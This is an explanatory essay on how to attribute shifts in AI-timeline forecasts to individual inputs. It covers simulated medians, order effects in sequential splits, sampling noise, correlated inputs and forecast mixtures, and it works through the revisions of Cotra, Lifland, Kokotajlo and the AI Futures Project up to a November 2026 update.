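Mei and Lin divide the change in each simulated path among the inputs, then average each input's credits over all the paths. These averages add up to the change in the mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Medians do not have this property, so a timeline forecaster who averaged the credits from individual simulations could get a total that differs from the change in the forecast median.

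## Medians that come from simulation: Davidson's distribution, the AI 2027 model and the August 2026 mixture

Crox's four runs were central runs, but many timeline forecasts are medians of simulations. Davidson's model gives both kinds of date. With every input at its default value, full automation arrives in about 2040. When the inputs vary, the median is 2043.3. Full automation arrives by 2032.7 in a fifth of the runs, and in 11% it has not arrived by 2100. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website with these results.

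The gap of 3.3 years is about as large as the effect of Crox's growth figures when they change last, so his runs cannot show how a change in the simulated median would divide between growth and the training requirement. Finding that split requires M(S) to be the median of a whole simulation that draws the inputs in S from their new distributions and the others from their old ones. Substitution and averaging then work as before, but each hybrid takes thousands of runs instead of one.

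### Why the two dates differ

With one uncertain input, a central run usually gives the simulated median, because the middle value of the input produces the middle date. With several inputs, it often doesn't. Suppose a milestone has two stages, each equally likely to take half a year, one year or two years. The central run uses one year for each stage, so it takes two years. The nine equally likely combinations take 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 years, so the simulated median is 2.5 years. It is higher because a slow stage adds a whole year while a fast one saves only half a year.

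Now suppose the forecaster becomes less sure about the stages and replaces the three values with a quarter of a year, one year and four years. The medians of the inputs have not moved, but the median of the forecast has:

| Stages with the wider distribution | Central run, years | Simulated median, years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2.5 |
| First only | 2 | 2.25 |
| Second only | 2 | 2.25 |
| Both | 2 | 4.25 |

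Splitting the central run would attribute none of the change to the extra uncertainty, although that uncertainty lengthened the forecast by 1.75 years. One-at-a-time substitution does worse, because it attributes a three-month shortening to each change. The Shapley method attributes half of the 1.75 years to each. Distributions with only three values exaggerate these shifts, but widening a skewed input can also move the median of a smooth distribution.

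### A median can jump

Some models produce two groups of runs, one early and one late. Suppose 45% of runs arrive evenly between the start of 2026 and the start of 2028, and the rest arrive evenly between 2030 and 2050. The median is 2031.8. If new evidence raises the share of fast runs by seven points, the shift in the median depends on where the share started:

| Share of fast runs | Old median | New median | Years earlier |
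|---|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 37% | 2035.7 | 2034.1 | 1.6 |
| From 45% to 52% | 2031.8 | 2027.9 | 3.9 |

In the second row the share passes 50%, so the median jumps across the two years in which no run arrives.

For small revisions, a simple formula gives the size of the shift:

shift in the median ≈ ΔP / f

Here ΔP is the change in the probability of arrival by the old median date, and f is the probability density at the median, in probability per year. In the first row, the probability of arrival by 2035.7 rises by five points rather than seven, because some of the runs that became fast would have arrived by then anyway. Dividing by the density of about three points a year gives the median's shift of 1.6 years. When few runs arrive near the median, f is small and a minor revision can move the median far.

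Jumps also make unrelated revisions interact. Suppose a forecaster starts with 45% fast runs and makes two changes that each add four percentage points. Whichever change comes first moves the median by 1.4 years, to 2030.4. The other then moves it by 2.5 years, to 2027.9. The changes are identical, so it would be misleading to call one nearly twice as important as the other. The Shapley method gives them equal shares, but readers should still know that neither change alone would have brought the median into the 2020s.

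### Did one assumption set the AI 2027 median?

Critics including Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal made a related complaint about the time-horizon extrapolation, the simpler of the two models behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasters assumed superexponential growth in 40% to 45% of the runs, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together can never take more than 45 months, however far AI has to go. Johnson and titotal argued that these runs largely determined the median and that readers could easily miss the assumption.

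One test lowered the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. If each doubling took 4.5 months, they would add 13.5 years. Under superexponential growth, they add only about eight months if the original requirement was 16 doublings. Both figures leave out the speed-up from AI-assisted research. In the test, the most common arrival date was still in mid 2026.

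The median did move, however, from 2027 to 2035. Eli Lifland pointed this out in reply and said that similar early dates were reasonable if superexponential growth was possible. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that the starting point hardly mattered. Because only 45% of runs are superexponential, the median still depends on the other 55%. If the superexponential runs all arrive first, the median is the date by which the fastest 9% of the other runs have arrived, so it depends on the early tail of those runs and hardly at all on their typical date.

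Lifland conceded part of the criticism. He thought the model probably behaved wrongly when the time horizon started very low, because it kept the chance of aggressive superexponential growth fixed, whereas he would have made it much lower. The critics' test had therefore changed one input while holding another at a value that no longer made sense. He also agreed that the write-up could have given the assumption more prominence.

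The AI Futures Project later said that the weight on superexponential growth should have been higher than 45%. One of its arguments was that very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones, so an AI that can manage a 1,000-year project needs to learn relatively little to manage a 2,000-year one.

The group's figures for its other corrections allow a rough estimate of how far a larger weight on superexponential growth would have moved the median. Fixing the problems that the critics had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. After the fixes, about 20% of the runs therefore arrived between the end of 2027 and November 2029, or 11 points a year. At that rate, seven points more weight on superexponential growth would bring the median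 forward by at most about eight months. The real model had no gap between arrival dates for the median to jump across, so a small change in the weight mattered less than it would have in the invented example.

Fixing a bug in the interpolation of AI's effect on research moved the median by nine months by itself, which is the fix's first-in effect. The remaining 18 of the 27 months are the last-in effect of all the other corrections together. Measuring the bug fix's own last-in effect would require another simulation.

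### How much of a shift is noise?

Two simulations with the same inputs but different random draws give slightly different medians. With N runs, the standard error of the median is approximately:

1 / (2 f √N)

The share of runs with arrival dates before the true median varies from one simulation to the next with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√N). Dividing this error in probability by f gives the formula's error in years, just as dividing ΔP by f gave a shift.

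In Davidson's distribution, the probability of full automation rises by 2.8 points a year on average between the 20th percentile and the median, and by 1.1 points a year between the median and the 80th percentile, which is 2070.3. A density of about 0.02 a year at the median is therefore a reasonable guess. It gives these standard errors:

| | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One median | 0.8 years | 0.25 years |
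| Difference between two medians | 1.1 years | 0.35 years |
| Interaction, from four medians | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |

With 1,000 runs, an interaction as large as the two years in Crox's update would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the error in the difference between two medians to 0.1 years would take about 125,000 runs per simulation. Forecasts with less spread need far fewer runs. In the AI 2027 model, where the probability rises by 11 percentage points a year near the median, 1,000 runs give an error of less than two months for a single median.

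Adding up the credits does not reveal this noise. In sequential substitution, the intermediate medians cancel out of the sum, along with their sampling errors, so the credits add up exactly to the total change even if half of them are mostly noise.

Reusing the same random draws works much better than adding runs. For each run, the modeller draws a random percentile for every input and saves it. If run 17 has compute growth at its 80th percentile, the old simulation uses the 80th percentile of the old distribution and the new one uses the 80th percentile of the new distribution. Inputs that haven't changed keep the same values. If the draws happen to produce unusually many slow runs, both medians are delayed by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the error.

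If two medians have the same standard error, s, and their errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of their difference is s × √(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.95, that standard error for 1,000 runs of Davidson's model would fall from 1.1 years to about 0.25. Independent draws would need 20 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

The code has to keep a separate list of draws for each input. If all inputs draw from a single random sequence, adding one input changes the draws of every input after it, and the simulations are no longer matched. Repeating the split with a few fresh sets of draws is a sensible check, since an unlucky set can distort the old and new simulations in the same way.

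### Inputs that vary together

So far, each input has varied independently. In real forecasts some inputs are linked, which affects the median. If the two stages in the earlier example always run fast, normal or slow together, the possible totals are 1, 2 and 4 years. The median is then 2 years instead of 2.5, although each stage has the same distribution as before. Giving both stages the wider distribution no longer changes the median, whereas it added 1.75 years when they were independent.

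*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, correlates its inputs for how quickly AI improves at coding with those for how quickly it improves at research taste, meaning skill in choosing research directions and experiments. This is one reason why early arrival and rapid later progress tend to occur in the same runs. Kokotajlo was unsure that they should. He reasoned that if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have accumulated more computing power by then, which could make later progress extremely fast. A forecaster who came to agree with him could change the correlation without changing any input's own distribution, and this would still count as a revision.

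A forecaster who replaces one linked distribution must therefore decide whether to change the others. Suppose a forecaster raises the expected rate of progress in research taste. If the percentiles stay linked, the runs with the fastest coding progress still have the fastest progress in taste, and the distribution for coding doesn't change. But if the forecaster believes that evidence about taste is also evidence about coding, the coding distribution should move too. Drawing taste independently would be the worst choice, because it would remove the link and count the effect of removing it as an effect of the change in taste.

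This choice came up in August 2026, after preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste on a set of checkable tasks. The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland raised two of his taste inputs partly because of this research. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, said the results were also a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner, since human-level coding is probably nearer if human-level taste is. He noted that the model did not use taste this way. If he changed his coding inputs to reflect the evidence, a split by input would attribute the shift to coding, although the evidence was about taste.

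*Decomposing the Composition Effect* (Rothe, 2012) gives a way to separate these effects. Rothe examines how much of the change in American men's wages between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s came from changes in their education, experience, union coverage and other characteristics. The method holds the relationship between characteristics and wages fixed and changes only the distribution of the characteristics, much as a timeline forecaster keeps the model and changes its inputs.

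Rothe argues that a change in a percentile cannot in general be divided among the inputs alone without arbitrary choices, even when the outcome is a plain sum. Suppose an arrival time is the sum of two normally distributed stages, each with a standard deviation of three years, and a small random term with a standard deviation of one year. Raising the correlation between the stages from 0 to 0.5 moves the 90th percentile 1.2 years later. Neither stage's own distribution has changed, so there is no good reason to credit either stage. The median does not move here, because the distribution is symmetrical, but timeline distributions rarely are.

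The proposed split has a direct contribution for each input, the interactions, and a separate "dependence effect" for changes in how the inputs vary together. For wages, the results were as follows, in units close to percentage points:

| Source of the change | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contributions of six characteristics | 4.2 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Interactions | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
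| Dependence effect | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Total effect of characteristics | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 |

The direct contributions are close to the total at the median but more than twice the total at the 10th percentile, so ignoring the other two rows would badly overstate how much these characteristics raised low wages. A timeline forecaster explaining a change in the earliest plausible date could have the same problem, even if the direct contributions nearly added up to the change in the median.

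The dependence effect also varies with the order of the changes. Rothe changes the characteristics first and then the links between them, so the figures in the table are last-in effects.

Forecasters can easily apply this method with the shared draws described above, because the saved percentiles already contain the correlations between the inputs. Reusing the percentiles while replacing one input's distribution keeps those correlations fixed. Forecasters can replace the percentiles instead to measure the effect of new correlations.

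### A forecast made of three methods

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone to set the effective compute required for the Automated Coder. It added one method based on coding uplift and another based on extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and estimating what that revenue would be when the milestone arrived. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, with most of the weight on uplift, and the model combined the results into a mixture.

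For any date t, the probability of arrival in the mixture is:

P(t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + w₃ × P₃(t)

Here P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities from the three methods, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1. The weights are inputs, so changing them is a revision even if no method's own forecast has changed. The earlier forecast amounts to a mixture with all its weight on time horizons.

The median of a mixture is not the weighted average of its methods' medians. In the example with two groups of runs, the fast group's median is 2027 and the slow group's is 2040. Raising the fast group's weight from 45% to 52% moves the weighted average of the two medians by 0.9 years, but it moves the mixture's median by 3.9 years.

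Changing the weights on the three methods moves the combined median little if their medians are close, and not at all if they are identical. Kokotajlo's methods gave "basically the same answer", so the last-in effect of the new weights, measured with his August inputs already in place, can hardly have mattered. The first-in effect would combine the new weights with his old inputs, but he had no old inputs for the uplift and revenue methods, so it makes sense to treat each new method's weight and inputs as one item.

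Kokotajlo's median moved from mid 2028 in the spring to November 2027 in August. If the weights explain little of this shift, several other changes could explain the rest:

- The group corrected an approximation that had made the model's dates too early.
- It decided that its forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this.
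- Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because AI progress had been going at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, which pointed to mid 2027.

Only the one-month adjustment is quantified. The correction should have moved the date later, so the changes that moved it earlier may have been larger than the net shift.

Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed. He had to make this adjustment by hand, since a mixture of three identical distributions is as wide as each of them. The adjustment seems reasonable but should be small. The methods share a model of compute growth and AI-assisted research, so a mistake there would affect all three dates. The forecasters also guessed many of the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, though its forecasters mostly avoided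 looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

### Splitting a probability instead

A forecaster can also attribute the change in the probability of arrival by a fixed year, rather than the shift in the median, to individual inputs. Halstead, for example, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

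An adjustment of about ten points can shift some dates in a forecast by many more months than others. Halstead's final forecast, which Lifland and colleagues published, has a median of January 2029. The probability rises by ten points in the following year and then by only about four points a year until 2035. A ten-point cut therefore delays dates near the median by roughly a year and dates in the early 2030s by about two and a half years.

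Using the probability of arrival by a chosen date instead of the median removes the jumps. The two identical revisions that moved a median by 1.4 and 2.5 years each add four percentage points to the probability of arrival by 2028, in either order. The sampling error is also easier to control, because with 1,000 runs it never exceeds 1.6 percentage points, even if few runs have arrival dates near the chosen one.

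When a mixture's weights are fixed, the effects of revising different methods add up. If uplift has a weight of 60% and its probability for a given year rises by ten points, that revision adds six points to the forecast, whatever happens to the other methods. This no longer holds when the weights also change. Suppose a forecaster with two methods, A and B, raises B's weight from 20% to 60%, while new evidence raises B's probability of arrival by 2030 from 70% to 80%. A's probability stays at 40%.

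| Points added to the probability of arrival by 2030 | New weights | New evidence for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights change first | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Evidence changes first | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Average | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The order matters because the formula multiplies each weight by a probability. Inputs within a single method can also interact. For example, a simulation run may give an arrival date before 2030 only if both compute and algorithms grow quickly. These interactions remain when the output is a probability instead of a date.

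Simulation makes interactions between inputs easier to examine. The probability of arrival by 2030 is the share of runs in which arrival happens by then. If the old and new forecasts use the same random draws, the modeller can divide the change in each run among the inputs and average each input's credit over all runs. These averages add up to the change in the forecast's probability, as they would for a mean but not for a median. The modeller can also look up which runs changed from late to early only when two inputs changed together.

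The main disadvantage is that someone has to choose the year. Raising the share of fast runs from 45% to 52% in the earlier example adds seven points to the probability of arrival by 2028, 3.5 points by 2040 and nothing by 2050. A revision that affected only the slow runs could have a larger effect in later years, so the choice of year could change which revision ranks higher. Forecasters should choose the year before they see the split, or publish splits for several years.

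## Lists of reasons without a split: Cotra in 2022 and the AI Futures Project in April 2026

A reader can make hybrid runs only if the forecaster publishes a model and both sets of inputs. Many forecasters publish less, naming the causes of a revision, sometimes ranking them, and giving a number only for the total change.

### Cotra's seven reasons

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, from about 2050 to 2040. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives seven reasons for the earlier date, "roughly in order of importance":

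1. AI can be transformative with fewer abilities. Cotra had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough, because such AI would soon build AI that could do the rest.
2. Early transformative AI may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so developers could train it on short tasks.
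3. Scaling up language models to roughly the size of the brain might be enough, and she gave this possibility its own weight.
4. Growing investment, and help from AI itself, could speed up research.
5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale.
6. AI had made faster progress on some benchmarks than forecasters expected.
7. Computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

Only the fourth reason involves algorithmic progress, which Scott Alexander later blamed in Astral Codex Ten for making Cotra's 2020 forecast too late.

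Cotra also had reasons for a later date. New research had found that large models need more training data than she had assumed, and companies had been slow to turn language models into useful products. She thought these reasons were much weaker than her reasons for an earlier date, but she did not say how many years any of the reasons moved her forecast.

### What a ranking can mean

A ranking alone gives little information about the size of each contribution. If seven contributions add up to ten years and none is negative, the largest could be anywhere from 1.4 to ten years, and the smallest could be anywhere from zero to 1.4. Cotra's reasons for a later date raise these limits, because the seven reasons for an earlier date must then add up to more than ten years.

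The top three reasons are also hard to separate, because all three reflect Cotra's lower bar for transformative AI. She had seen little evidence that AI could learn new skills more efficiently than she had thought, but with the lower bar she no longer expected early transformative AI to need this ability. The lower bar also made short training tasks seem more likely to suffice, which was why she now gave language models their own weight. Listing this change of mind as a single item would have left five items, with the top one further ahead of the rest.

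The lower bar can change how important the language-model route is, as an invented example shows. Suppose transformative AI is 15 years away if short training tasks are enough and 30 years away if they aren't. Lowering the bar raises the probability that short tasks are enough from 20% to 40%, and considering language models cuts the 15 years to 5.

| Years taken off the average wait | Lower bar | Language-model route | Total |
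|---|---|---|---|
| Bar changes first | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Language-model route changes first | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Measuring how far the forecast moved at each step would rank the language-model route above the bar when working down the list, and below it when working up. The fair comparison puts both reasons in the same position. The bar then has the larger effect, at 3 years against 2 if each changes first and 5 against 4 if each changes last. With two reasons, the changed-first and changed-last comparisons always agree on the ranking, because the interaction counts equally for both reasons. With three or more they can disagree, as they did for G and c in the small model.

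The price correction, seventh and last on Cotra's list, is the only reason with a factor that can be converted into years. It multiplies the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. At the 3.6x yearly growth in effective compute that Alexander attributes to her 2020 forecast, this moves the date 1.7 years earlier. But Cotra expected spending to become harder to increase by the 2040s or 2050s. If only prices and algorithms were improving, each doubling every two and a half years, the same correction would move the date about four years. It therefore probably had a larger effect if applied to her old date of 2050 than if applied after the lower bar had already moved the date into the years when spending was growing fast. Listing it last is reasonable if she considered it after the other reasons.

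The ranking might also differ at another point in the distribution. The date by which Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI moved about six years earlier, from 2032 to 2026, while the date for a 60% chance moved 14 years earlier, from 2064 to 2050. Cotra does not specify in the list which of these movements the order of importance refers to.

Cotra published one change that she could have divided among her reasons. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. She interpreted this as meaning that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. If the pieces of evidence are independent, such factors multiply and their logarithms add, so each reason could have its own share of the total. Shares in percentage points would still depend on the order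 in which the evidence is counted. Two equally strong pieces would raise her probability from 15% to 24% and then to 35%, so the first would add nine points and the second eleven. But her top three reasons are far from independent, so even their factors would depend on the order.

### Reconstructing April 2026

The AI Futures Project's revision of April 2026 is easier to work with because two of the reasons are numbers. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the AI Futures Project listed four main reasons:

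- It switched to a newer version of the time-horizon measurements.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.
- He cut the 80% time horizon that the milestone requires from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The list doesn't give the number of years each item contributed to the shift, unlike the group's December 2025 comparison of its models. The new measurements and results partly explain the shorter doubling time, so giving all four items a share of the shift would count some of the evidence twice. The shift can therefore be divided between only two inputs.

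The split below assumes that time horizons grow exponentially. It is an illustration and not the project's model:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

With a work year of 2,000 hours, the requirement falls from 6,000 hours to 2,000. If the current 80% horizon is one hour, the wait falls from 69 months to 44. The shorter doubling time accounts for 18.8 months of that drop if it changes first and 16.4 if it changes last. The lower requirement accounts for 8.7 months if it changes first and 6.3 if it changes last.

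One hour is a round guess, but a measurement exists. METR, the research organisation that produces the time-horizon data, had Opus 4.6 as its best model by 50% horizon in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives its 80% horizon as 76 minutes after a correction for errors in the estimated task lengths, and puts the correction at 9%, so the uncorrected figure is about 70 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data file, also has 70 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 170. Starting from 70 minutes, the four runs are:

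| Doubling time | Required horizon | Months to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 67.8 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 49.3 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 59.1 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 43.0 |

The total shift is 24.8 months, which divides as follows:

| Months earlier | First-in | Last-in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter doubling time | 18.5 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| Lower requirement | 8.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

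The measured starting horizon hardly changes the split. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings wherever the trend starts, so the credit for the requirement stays the same. The credit for the doubling time falls by 1.5 months each time the starting horizon doubles. The measurement is very uncertain, and METR found that reasonable alternative ways of fitting its curve could double the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6. But across the whole confidence interval, the average credit for the doubling time stays between 15.4 and 19.4 months, always more than twice the credit for the requirement.

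The starting horizon is also an input, and it had changed since December. Metavert gives 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At the old doubling time of 5.5 months, 49 minutes becomes 70 in a little under three months, roughly the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. By this measure Opus 4.6 was about where the old trend would have put it, so the new starting point moved the date very little. METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Starting from that model's 80% horizon of about 90 minutes would reduce the change attributed to the doubling time by another half a month.

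Lifland's revision shows how much an unchanged input can matter. He cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, a smaller cut than Kokotajlo's, and the list mentions no change to the time horizon he requires. Yet his median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid 2030. If he still required a horizon of 125 years, as he had in December, the exponential formula gives 17.7 remaining doublings, so cutting a month from each shortens the total by 17.7 months. At Kokotajlo's old requirement, the same cut would have shortened it by only 12.3 months.

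One can split the gap between the two forecasters in the April update in the same way as a change over time, treating Kokotajlo's inputs as the old values and Lifland's as the new ones. The exponential formula puts their forecasts 37 months apart. The requirement accounts for 28 to 31 of those months and the doubling time for 5 to 9. Their published medians were only about two years apart, so the formula exaggerates the gap, just as it exaggerates Kokotajlo's shift.

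### Why the real shift was smaller

Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months, compared with 25 in the illustration. The main reason is probably that his model is superexponential, so the last doublings before the milestone are the fastest. Removing 1.6 of them saves little time, and shortening all the doublings by the same proportion saves less when the total time to the milestone is shorter.

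If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the superexponential runs of the *AI 2027* model, the wait falls from 40.0 months to 27.1, a shift of 12.9 months. Averaged over the two orders, the doubling time accounts for 10.5 months and the requirement for 2.4, so the requirement's share drops from 30% to 18%.

The real shift lies between the two illustrations, which both leave out the rest of the model. AI-assisted research speeds up the later doublings further, which should make the shift smaller. Slower growth in computing power and staff makes it larger, because an earlier milestone avoids some of the slow years. This second effect may be large. When Kokotajlo tried an exponential trend in December, shortening the doubling time to about four months moved the AI Futures Project model's date forward from 2034 to 2030. In the simple formula, the same change moves the date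 forward by only a year and a half.

The April revision also included small changes, such as a new estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers. The group mentioned other evidence, including Claude Code's annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion and predictions by researchers at AI companies. None of this evidence had its own input in the model. It may have made Kokotajlo more comfortable with a four-month doubling time, in which case the split above already includes its effect under doubling time.

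### Lifland's dated log

Some forecasters record their revisions as they make them, or reconstruct the record later. Lifland has published a history of his medians for AI that can match leading human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work, with a reason for each change:

| Date | Median | Change, years | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | −10 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
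| January 2024 | 2038 | −12 | Not sure; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and Cotra's update |
| Mid 2024 | 2035 | −3 | Not sure; partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | −3 | Early results from the *AI 2027* timelines model, and high scores on a test of AI research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | −1 | Further results from that model |
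| July 2025 | 2033 | +2 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | +2 | Early results from the group's next model |

This is a sequential split that follows the order of events. As in every sequential split, the parts add up to the total change, which here is 25 years. It needs no hybrid forecasts, because Lifland actually held each intermediate forecast. Its weakness is that it depends on his memory, and he no longer knows exactly why he made the changes of January and mid 2024, which together moved his median by 15 years. One of the reasons he guesses is Cotra's update, which has not itself been split by input.

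The log records what changed Lifland's mind and when. It doesn't show what he would believe now if one of these things had not happened, which is often what people want to know. The benchmark results of 2022 moved his median by ten years, but without them he would probably still have given much the same date in November 2025, rather than 2045. By then he had seen GPT-4 and several later generations of AI, and he was using a model based on time horizons. The last-in effect of those benchmark results may therefore be close to zero.

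Reading the entries for the group's own models this way is even more misleading. Between December 2024 and April 2025, model results and some benchmark scores took four years off his forecast. Between July and November 2025, corrections, a better model and the evidence about programmers put four years back. After more than a year of modelling, his median was the same as in mid 2024. The corrections account for about two years in the log, but if the group had found the mistakes before December 2024, there might have been little to correct.

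Kokotajlo's revision is hard to attribute in a different way. When he moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. One could attribute the one-year shift to the argument or to the slowdown, and the date of the revision doesn't show which, since the slowdown affected his median only once he heard the argument.

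A log also has to use the same milestone throughout. Kokotajlo's recorded median fell from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the 2050 figure is a guess based on his 40% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the 2030 figure is his median for a "point of no return". Part of the 20-year drop may therefore come from the change in milestone.

### Judgement added to the output

The last kind of cause doesn't correspond to any input. In December 2025, for example, Lifland adjusted the model's forecast from late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for mistakes and data shortages. He had some grounds for distrusting the model, because the group's previous model had forecast December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while he had said 2030, and he now thought 2030 looked more accurate. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 he again moved the model's forecast later for the same two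 reasons.

If the adjustment is a fixed number of years added to the model's output, the change in each is its exact contribution to the change in the final forecast, whatever order they are updated in. But forecasters rarely say whether they think of an adjustment this way. In December, the model's date was about five years away and Lifland's was six and a half, so he could have been adding a year and a half or lengthening the wait by 30%.

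Suppose new inputs then shorten the model's wait from five years to three. If the adjustment is a fixed number of years, the final forecast moves by two years. If it is 30% of the wait, it shrinks from 1.5 years to 0.9, so the forecast moves by 2.6 years. A forecaster who records the adjustment as a percentage would attribute all 2.6 years to the inputs, because the percentage hasn't changed. Another who makes the same forecasts but records the adjustment in years would have to attribute 0.6 of those years to judgement.

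The published figures do not allow even this partial split of Lifland's April revision, because the April list does not separate the model's output from his adjustment. The total change is also uncertain by a few months, because the list gives his earlier median as early 2032, while the December announcement gave it as mid 2032.

A forecaster can also move an adjustment into the model. If Lifland built data shortages into it, the model would give a later date and he could drop that part of his adjustment. A split would then show a delay from the new model structure and an equal acceleration from judgement, though he had not changed his mind. A judgement can also enter the model as an input. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement came from his impression of Opus 4.6, and it counts as an input only because the model has a parameter for it.

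Some judgements don't change the median. In December, Kokotajlo weighed an intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, a wish to err towards later dates, and private information that pointed to earlier ones. He kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. He said he planned to revisit the private information within about three months. The April list doesn't mention that information, so outsiders cannot tell whether it influenced the new inputs.

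Cotra was unusually open about influences on her forecast that a model would normally leave out. A large revision could make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise too little. Most of her social circle expected AI soon, and she had heard two years of criticism that her timelines were too long and hardly any that they were too short. She also wrote that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. Her seven reasons may therefore not explain all of the ten-year change in her median.

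## When new evidence moves many inputs at once: the November 2026 update

When the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April 2026, it published old and new values for its main inputs, so outsiders could try to divide the change in the median among them. Its 10 November update has no such list. The group kept its model's input distributions and discarded the simulation runs that were inconsistent with a new measurement. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only even odds that the forecast milestone would arrive before 2029.

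The milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland and colleagues define as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best without AI. It requires more than the Automated Coder, which replaces only programmers.

### Where the factor of 1.7 comes from

The measurement came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

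That figure already comes from an attribution, so it depends on a convention. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra pace gives 1.8.

Uncertainty about the total matters more. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, which would put AI's part between 1.2x and 2.4x on the logarithmic scale. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. AI's part would then be 1.3x.

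The 80% is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24x faster, which would leave a factor of 1.6 for AI. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI. If the two contributed equally to a doubling in the pace of progress, each would account for a factor of 1.4.

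The two causes are hard to separate because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. One could therefore credit AI with part of the effect of the extra computing power. Outsiders cannot determine from the report how much to credit to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Filtering simulated histories

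Each run of the AI Futures Project's model produces a whole history, including how much AI speeds up research at each date. To filter the runs, the modeller keeps those in which the speed-up in November 2026 is close to 1.7x, discards the rest, and takes the median arrival date of the survivors. The speed-up is an output of the model, so the modeller never gives any input a new value. Instead, each run gets a new probability:

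new probability = old probability / probability of a match

This applies to runs that match, and the new probability of every other run is zero.

The inputs still change, because the surviving runs are unusual. In these runs, AI usually had more research taste in September 2026 than in the group's simpler extrapolation of research taste. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher.

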